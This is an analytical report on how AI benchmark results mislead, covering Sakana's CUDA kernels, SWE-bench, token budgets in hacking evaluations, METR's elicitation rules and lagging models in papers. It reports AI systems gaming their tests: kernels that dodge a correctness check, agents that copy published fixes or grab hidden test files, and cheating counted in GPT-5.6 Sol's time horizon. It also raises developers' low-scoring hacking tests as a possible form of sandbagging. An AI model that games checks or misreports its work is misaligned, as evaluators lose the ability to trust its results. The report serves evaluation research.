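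Sakana apologized and explained, in a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had exploited weaknesses in the tasks and a memory flaw in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, expected the corrected gains to be closer to 10–100%, according to a Nikkei Asia headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

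The test compares a kernel's output with PyTorch's output for the same input and measures how long the kernel took. Neither the comparison nor the timing shows directly that the kernel did the calculation. If the test runs PyTorch first and then reuses the same memory for the kernel's output, the correct answer may still be there, so a kernel that does nothing could pass the comparison in almost no time.

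Some tasks also allowed large speedups without any flaw in the check. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the revised paper, describe two of them:

- One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version treats the diagonal matrix like any other. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, this takes a billion multiplications, although a million would be enough. A kernel that left out the zeros was 51 times as fast. The speedup was real, but the baseline was weak.
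- The other task applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one entry, so its share is always 1, and the final output doesn't depend on the input. A kernel that filled in the 1 directly was 124 times as fast. Its answer is correct for every input, so testing more inputs would not have exposed it.

Lange and colleagues looked for such problems in 200 of the KernelBench tasks. For example, they excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel that returned only zeros would never be off by more than 0.01. They also excluded tasks whose output barely changed with the input. When they removed all the tasks they considered contaminated, the average speedup of their improved system fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

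The lower figure is more credible, but it depends on the filter. Lange and colleagues list 88 excluded tasks, most of which were excluded only because an AI model judged the PyTorch version inefficient. The evaluation organization METR had earlier found problems in about 40. The 1.49 figure also does not directly correct the February results, because the improved system used newer models. The original median of 1.34 was already modest, because a few false speedups hardly affect a median. They affect an average much more, since a single false 100-fold speedup among 200 tasks raises it by about 0.5.

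The timer also counted the time the main processor took to prepare each kernel and start it on the graphics chip. For a small kernel, this can take longer than the calculation, so the recorded time is a poor measure of how good the kernel is.

The revised paper introduced a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which times kernels in several ways and checks them with different starting values and input sizes. The best kernels on this benchmark were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. But among them, kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes that the system had not optimized for, while one for a more complex image-recognition task kept its advantage.

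False speedups are especially dangerous in a search like Sakana's, which generates many kernels and favors the fastest. A correct kernel that is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch will rank below a faulty one that appears 100 times as fast. The best results are therefore the most likely to be wrong, and they can distort later research if others use them as baselines.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) avoids this problem in its comparison with Sakana's published archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch's own functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Without this review, Sakana's system would have looked better than it was. The comparison still relies on Sakana's reported speedups, which were measured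 with older software and a different timing method.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) evaluates the optimized code on held-out tasks, which the agent cannot use while it works. This makes it easy to spot a gain that appears only on the tasks it could use.

### Agents that looked up the published fix

The problem also arises on benchmarks that test bug fixing. Their tasks come from real projects where the bugs were fixed long ago, so the solutions are often public. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) examines how often AI agents used them. Jain works at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool.

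Cursor used an AI agent to review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to the SWE-bench tests. The reviewer saw the problem and the full record of each attempt, but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. Jain gives no error rate for the reviewer.

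In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's git history. The benchmark's copy of that history included changes made after the bug report, among them the fix. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed these later changes, but Cursor was using an older copy.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again, removing the project's history before each attempt and blocking the internet except for sites that supply software packages. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

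| Model | Pro, open | Pro, restricted | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | fell by less than 1 point | | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Restricting access to the internet and the project's history also reduces the apparent progress between models. Opus 4.8 leads the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points on the Multilingual benchmark with open access, but by 6.0 points with restricted access. More than half of the apparent improvement in repairing software therefore depended on that access.

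The 63% figure still overstates how much the score depended on copying. Attempts that retrieved the fix account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. This estimate is rough because the reviewer may have made mistakes and scores vary between runs.

Some of the 14-point drop may also come from something other than copied fixes. An agent without internet access also cannot read online documentation, and Cursor didn't test that effect separately. Opus 4.6's score barely fell under the same restrictions, which suggests that documentation matters little, but a newer model may make more use of it. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

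Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Composer 2.5 and prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose tasks come from private projects. But the results were unfavorable to Composer. It had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, where its gap behind Opus 4.8 grew from 12.4 points to 19.0. On the Multilingual benchmark, it fell from ninth to last among the 18 configurations Jain lists. These results make it less likely that the test was biased, although CursorBench is harder for outsiders to check than a public benchmark.

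A programmer who runs into a bug in an open-source library should check whether someone has already fixed it, and an agent that did the same would save its user time. Jain accepts that some evaluations should test how well agents use such information. The objection is to using the resulting score to predict how an agent will handle a new bug that has no published fix.

Under SPEC's rule about compilers, searching for existing fixes isn't a "benchmark special", because it is useful well beyond the benchmark, but it works only for bugs that someone has already solved in public. Reading later changes in the supplied history is harder to defend, because maintainers working on an unsolved bug have no later changes to read. Jain also found an agent that obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code, which has no legitimate counterpart in ordinary work.

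NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to make sure that tasks and scoring reflect what the evaluation is intended to measure. If a test is meant to measure how well a model repairs new bugs, the model must not be able to look up the existing fixes. Blocking only the websites known to contain answers is less restrictive than cutting off the internet, but Epoch AI points out that someone has to keep the list of blocked sites up to date.

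### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

An agent doesn't have to look up a fix that its model has already seen in training. OpenAI gave such exposure as one of two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked repair tasks that it had published in August 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

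Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed. It found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required a particular function name that the task description didn't mention, and the tests for another 18.8% checked for unrelated features.

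The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

A model might pass some of the faulty tests if it remembers the original fix. For example, it may know from training a required function name that a programmer who had never seen it could only guess. Whale Alert reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini all reproduced exact fixes from the benchmark. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better memory of these fixes. Faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, since models differ in what they have memorized.

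OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Cursor's audit later showed that newer tasks do not solve the problem if agents can find the answers during the test. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed".

### Whose work the tasks represent

Senior SWE-Bench, a newer coding benchmark, is meant to measure the quality of a repair as well as whether it works. To count as "tasteful", a solution must score well enough with an AI grader and be less than twice as long as a reference solution. In one task Luu examined, the reference solution changes one line, which counts as two (one deleted and one added), so a tasteful solution may have at most three. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and it failed because the added line breaks put it over the limit.

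The grader was also inconsistent. Luu had it grade the same solutions from two models ten times, and its verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one 23% of the time. With another AI model as the grader, the number of solutions graded as tasteful fell by more than half. Nobody knows which grader is closer to the judgment of an experienced programmer.

Luu's criticism of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview, would apply even if the benchmark's grading were perfect. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and each model attempts each task four times. At comparable settings, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus 4.8 scored 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus did better on 22, and they tied on 34. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because two equally good models would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand comparisons.

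The result may still be irrelevant to a particular programmer. Luu mostly uses coding agents for serious work in the programming language Rust, but only four of the 79 tasks with different results involve Rust. One of the four is vaguely similar to something he has done in the past year. He concludes that the overall score is meaningless for his purposes. The usual error calculations assume a random sample, but nobody drew DeepSWE's tasks at random from Luu's work or anyone else's.

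In Luu's own tests, models ranked differently on different kinds of task. One test produced a ranking similar to DeepSWE's, while another's was closer to that of Senior SWE-Bench, on which Opus 4.8 ranked above the newer GPT-5.6. These results weaken the argument that a benchmark's tasks need not resemble a user's own because a good programmer in one language is usually good in others.

Luu's case is weaker where he calls DeepSWE's ranking implausible because it contradicts his experience and that of people he trusts. Those impressions also come from an unrecorded selection of tasks. He also judged most of the tasks by their names alone. Choosing a benchmark because its tasks look familiar isn't reliable either, since he has found that a benchmark can closely resemble a job and still rank models in the opposite order from how well they do the job.

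## Capability estimates and the computing budget allowed

Even with suitable tasks, a test can mislead by stopping too early. Heiser describes a published graph of a database's throughput for different numbers of clients. Throughput rises almost linearly across the graph, so the database appears to scale well. But the graph ends at 32 clients, one for each of the machine's processor cores. One client usually can't keep a core busy, so making full use of the hardware requires several clients per core. An independent measurement of the same system found that the database scaled very badly with more than one client per core.

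The published points were accurate, and repeating the measurements would only have confirmed them. But the graph stopped before the range where the database does worse, which made the database look better than it is. An AI test that stops a model at a low token budget has the same fault, but it can make the model look less capable than it is, because models often do better with more tokens.

### Larger budgets on hacking tasks

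Evaluators limit tokens, steps, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable. These limits used to make little difference, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in March 2026. Most models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely helped.

AISI and the security company Irregular each checked whether this was still true by testing models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in the agent's loop. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of an attempt to make room for more.

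The newer models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved by every model until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

AISI also found gains on longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The attack on one network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a company's protected database. The other attack takes seven steps and targets an industrial control system.

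Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in the company attack at 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain would raise that to between 15 and 16. Giving a model more tokens takes no expertise, so an unskilled attacker could do it too. The best single attempt completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

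Newer models soon did much better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated company attack from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts and the other simulation in 3 of 10. No model has completed the company attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

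### Seven benchmarks

Hacking may be unusual, so McFadyen and colleagues also looked at other fields. They tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Including AISI's existing results on 71 hacking tasks and The Last Ones brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right or, for medical conversations, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it was told only that the answer had been saved. A second AI model ended an attempt if the first kept submitting the same answer.

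The table shows how much scores rose between the budget evaluators typically allow and the study's higher limit. Some published limits are in minutes or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues converted these to tokens by checking how many their own models had used by that point.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
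| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains for the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are measured from the top of the typical range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary, instead measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks. Readers could therefore conclude from the same research that extra tokens hardly matter for software tasks or that they matter a lot, depending on whether the evaluation they have in mind allowed 7 million tokens or 1 million.

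The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks, because 11.7 points on 12 problems is an average of only 1.4 more problems solved, and the gain varied widely between models. The scores at low budgets may also be slightly too low, because McFadyen and colleagues checked what each long attempt had achieved after a given number of tokens instead of running separate short attempts. The evaluation organization METR (2026) points out in a July review of capability metrics that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, as a person would with a day instead of a week to finish a job. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

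AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, since every model reached a plateau within the usual budget. The Humanity's Last Exam results fit it less well, since the models gained 8.3 points without tools or feedback.

The reason an attempt ended can indicate whether the budget was too small. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of failed attempts ended because the model was repeating itself, so more tokens alone would probably not have helped. On TerminalBench, more than a third of failed attempts with feedback used up the budget.

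### What another 25 points would cost

AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The success rate is roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens and *b* is the gain per doubling.

In AISI's example, a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with the 50-million limit, so 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. If costs rose in proportion to the limit, the same test with 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $250,000.

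The smooth curve hides abrupt changes on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues' *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* represents a model's success on a single task as an S-shaped curve. The model almost never succeeds with too few tokens, then its chances rise steeply over a fairly narrow range of token counts. Different tasks need different numbers of tokens, so the average over many tasks rises gradually.

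This makes it risky to extrapolate beyond the tested budgets. A benchmark with few tasks that need between 10 million and 50 million tokens will show a plateau in that range, even if the model could solve longer tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain than the last.

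### Why progress looks faster with a larger budget

A token limit can also distort estimates of how quickly AI is improving. AISI and METR measure progress with a time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model can complete with a given probability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI compared 289 hacking and software tasks and found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as the time a person takes raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that distinguish the newest models from older ones.

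Suppose that last year's model can do one-hour tasks and this year's can do eight-hour tasks, but the computing budget is only enough for tasks of up to two hours. The test will show the time horizon doubling once in a year, from one hour to two. With a sufficient budget, it would show three doublings, or one every four months.

AISI's figures show a milder version of this effect. For models released over the previous year, the trend on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. At the frontier, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

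The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI's earlier analysis had no hacking task longer than 12 hours and only six of eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate exceeds the length of every task it tested. The shortage of long tasks is also one reason AISI had chosen to keep the limit at 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress. Without a limit, the models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The low limit made models comparable over time, and AISI acknowledged that it understated their ability. But the 60% difference means that a constant limit doesn't guarantee an accurate trend.

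The same correction may not apply in other fields. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from extra tokens on hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but found little sign of this on the other three benchmarks they analyzed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

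### METR's elicitation guidelines

Concern about underestimating models is older than these experiments. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for drawing out a model's full ability. The aim was to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because someone might steal it and train it further, and users might try many different prompts. Drawing out full ability also makes it harder for a developer to get a model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying ability.

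The procedure has three main steps:

1. Evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. They run it on a set of development tasks, study its failures and improve the setup.
3. They run it on a separate set of test tasks and review the remaining failures.

Without this separation, evaluators would test a scaffold on the same tasks they used to tune it, an error Heiser considers widespread in systems research.

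METR distinguishes three kinds of failure. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability and is easy to fix. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds. Evaluators should repair these failures even on the test tasks, or count the attempt as a success. A *real* failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious remedy. Evaluators should try to overcome these on the development tasks but count them as failures on the test tasks. A *tradeoff* is a failure whose remedy could cause problems on other tasks. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can repair tradeoffs or, after a reasonable effort to overcome them on the development tasks, count them as failures.

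METR counts it as a spurious failure when an incorrect token limit stops an attempt too soon. By this standard, too small a budget is a fault in the test, and evaluators should correct it before drawing conclusions about the model.

Even careful elicitation will leave some ability hidden, so evaluators may add a safety margin to the result. They then have to declare that the margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can check the declaration by trying to get better performance from the model. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it recommended this procedure, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

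METR's current practice keeps the main steps. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. METR then checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens.

More elicitation effort doesn't always raise the score. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. Neither company's scaffold was clearly better than METR's. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time and Codex did so 14.5% of the time. Raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. This agrees with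 the small gains AISI found on software benchmarks when budgets exceeded the typical range.

Developers now give outside evaluators some help with elicitation. For a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. But OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

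Written commitments can be vague about how much effort will go into elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for matching its elicitation to what an attacker might do. The developer promises further training, better prompts and suitable tools. It also intends to account for attackers' resources, but doesn't specify what it assumes those resources to be.

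### When a low score is good news

Elicitation is a form of tuning, but the incentives are often reversed. A systems researcher gains if the rival system is badly tuned, because the new system then looks better. The same incentive applied in the reinforcement-learning papers whose gains better prompting might have reproduced. A test for dangerous abilities may have no rival system, and the developer usually hopes to find that its own model can't do the dangerous task, which is a more likely result if the model is badly tuned.

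A company can have opposite incentives in two tests of the same model. It has good reason to use the best scaffold and a generous computing budget for the coding score in its launch announcement, but it has reason to prefer a low score on a hacking test that may delay the launch. A simple check would be to compare the effort put into the two tests. If the coding agent had 10 million tokens per task and the hacking agent had 1 million, the company should explain why.

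The error can be unintentional. A low score on a hacking test may not disappoint anyone, so nobody may look for a fault in the setup. METR's guidelines address this by forbidding evaluators to lower the total score by choosing which attempts to exclude or repeat. If the score falls significantly after such changes, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's result is a lower bound on what others could get the model to do, and that the developer should report it as one, together with the elicitation conditions. The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them if someone later finds a better way to elicit capabilities.

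A higher estimate isn't always more accurate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Outside evaluators can also have a reason to prefer alarming results, for example if they sell protection against the danger they measure.

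### What counts as a realistic budget

One objection to raising budgets is that money is limited. METR's July review cites work by Kapoor and colleagues, who warned that maximizing accuracy can lead to unbounded costs. In one of their examples, the programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems with one try, more than 15% with 1,000 tries and more than 30% with a million. If the score keeps rising with more tries, there may be no practical maximum to report.

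The objection is sound for unlimited budgets but much weaker for the ones AISI used. Its most expensive attempts at the hacking tasks cost less than $60, which many criminals could afford. The right token limit depends on whose abilities the test is meant to estimate. A test of what ordinary users can do with a cheap subscription needs a lower limit than a test of what a government could do, and both limits will need to rise if tokens become cheaper.

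When the score has no clear plateau, METR suggests measures such as how much money a model needs to reach a fixed score, or the largest budget at which it still does at least as well as a person with the same money. The cost should include any experiments the model runs as well as its tokens.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed often, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. AISI suggests setting the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack would be profitable, but it can miss rare abilities. In AISI's example, the model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so the smaller budget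 uses 40 million tokens per success, while the larger one could use up to 167 million. An attacker targeting one particular network may be willing to spend more for a better chance of getting in.

### Repeated answers and feedback

Another objection to McFadyen and colleagues' setup is that a student who can hand in 999 answers, and is told after each one whether it is right, will do better than a student who gets one try. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model could simply go through the options.

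Raising the computing budget beyond the typical level improved scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and by 8.3 points when it wasn't, so this feedback accounted for almost half of the larger gain. On FrontierMath, the gains were 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback explains very little of the improvement.

Even without feedback, an attempt counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. This scoring is generous to a model that can't reliably identify its correct answers. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The main results on how the budget affects scores stayed the same.

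In some tasks, users can realistically find out whether an answer worked. A hacker sees whether an attack succeeded, and a programmer can run the code. But a patient who asks a model for medical advice usually has no quick way to check the answer, so a score based on the best of many answers would overstate how useful the model is to the patient.

### Equal limits for different models

The same limit can affect two models very differently. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of electronic circuit layout, the time limit stopped GLM-5.3 Flash in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. More time might narrow the gap between their scores but probably wouldn't close it, because the related model GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra and still scored 0.48, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 0.75.

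McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range. This treats the models equally and shows whether their ranking depends on the budget. It would help to report how many attempts each budget cut short, since a budget that stops only one of the models is likely to bias the comparison.

Two tests can also use the same number of tokens in different ways. A budget of 50 million tokens allows one long attempt or 25 attempts of 2 million each. Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks in one attempt of 2 million tokens. If it has an independent 5% chance on every attempt at every task, 25 attempts will solve about 72% of the tasks (1 − 0.95²⁵). If it solves the same 5% every time, 25 attempts will still solve only 5%.

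McFadyen and colleagues found that, with the total budget held constant, replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the ten-attempt scores are achievable in practice only if someone can recognize the right answer.

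Comparisons between elicitation methods should also use equal computing budgets. A new scaffold that uses ten times as many tokens as the old one may score higher only because of the extra tokens. The fair baseline is the old scaffold with ten times its usual budget, used for one long attempt or several short ones, whichever works better. *When Agents Slow Down* uses repeated independent attempts as its reference. At the larger budgets it tested, the agents' gains per tenfold increase in tokens were shrinking. If that continues, a long attempt will lose its scaling advantage over repeated attempts.

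## Which models and which people academic papers compare

A test result applies only to the model tested, however large the token budget. In 2010 Nvidia complained that Intel had used an outdated graphics chip to judge graphics chips in general. AI research is more prone to this problem because developers release new models every few weeks or months, while a paper can take a year to appear. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the tested models were behind the frontier.

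They searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of academic work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT" in the title. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Medicine was the largest of the five fields they studied, ahead of law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

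### Measuring distance from the best model

The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Because not every model has been run on every benchmark and some benchmarks are harder than others, the index uses item response theory rather than a plain average. This method, from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a score of 60% counts for more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful.

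A paper's gap is the index of the best model available when the researchers ran their tests, minus the index of the best model they tested. If the best model they tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and the best available was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap would be 7.9 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways in which a paper can fall short:

- *Temporal lag*: a better model had come out by the time of the test.
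- *Tier lag*: the researchers tested a smaller sibling, such as GPT-4o mini, although the larger GPT-4o was available. Siblings count only if the developer released them within 90 days of each other.
- *Configuration underspecification*: the paper doesn't report settings such as the reasoning mode, tools or scaffold.

The index measures the first two in points. For the third, the audit counts how many papers report each setting. Because the index uses the best score each model has achieved on each benchmark in any setup, a result that researchers got with a poor prompt may be further from the frontier than the gap shows.

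### Old models and missing settings

The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

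Readers often can't work out the gap themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of these stated when the researchers ran the tests. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model. By comparison, 12 of the 50 papers in the security survey did not specify software versions.

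About half of the abstracts (52.5%) stated a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who read only the abstract would have no reason to think another model might do better.

Gringras and Salahshoor cite two other reviews with similar findings. Ko and colleagues found that 50.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the date of the test. That is much higher than 18.4%, but almost half the papers still omitted the date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the lag by the models' release dates instead of a capability index, and found that it was widening in 11,628 records of medical research.

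### How large the gap is

The size of the gap is more informative than the fact that it is positive. Nobody can test a model better than the best one available, so apart from dating errors the gap can only be zero or positive, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. Its size depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests.

Most papers don't give the date of testing, so the audit assumes it was 180 days before publication. If testing took place earlier, the best available model was weaker and the gap was smaller. The median gap is 14.84 points assuming no delay and 3.83 assuming a full year. For the 746 papers that give a testing date and results for a model with an index score, the median is 3.52.

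The 180-day assumption may therefore inflate the gap, but the 746 papers may also be unusual. Medical papers state the date far more often than coding papers (28% compared with 5%), and researchers who record dates carefully may also choose their models more carefully. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would help separate the two explanations. Until then, "between 3 and 15 points" is a safer summary than 10.45. There is better evidence that the gap is growing, because it widened under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales.

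Vague model names also affect the result. The audit counts 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing nothing better than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others name only "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023. By 2025, people who used ChatGPT usually got a newer model. When Gringras and Salahshoor interpreted the name according to the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

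The figure for smaller siblings is weaker still. The median difference was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers with a better sibling available, but 2,588 of these papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The audit's dates for the two models are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval it allows. Using OpenAI's date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero.

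A DeepSeek language model selected the papers and classified their conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor checked it by labeling a sample themselves. The model identified about 75% of the abstracts they had labeled as general claims about AI and wrongly included about 5% of the others. It put roughly 42% of all abstracts in this category. If the true share is *x*, then 0.75*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.42, which gives about 53%, close to the published 52.5%. Using only one author's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the author, so "about half" is a fair description.

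### When an old model still gives the right answer

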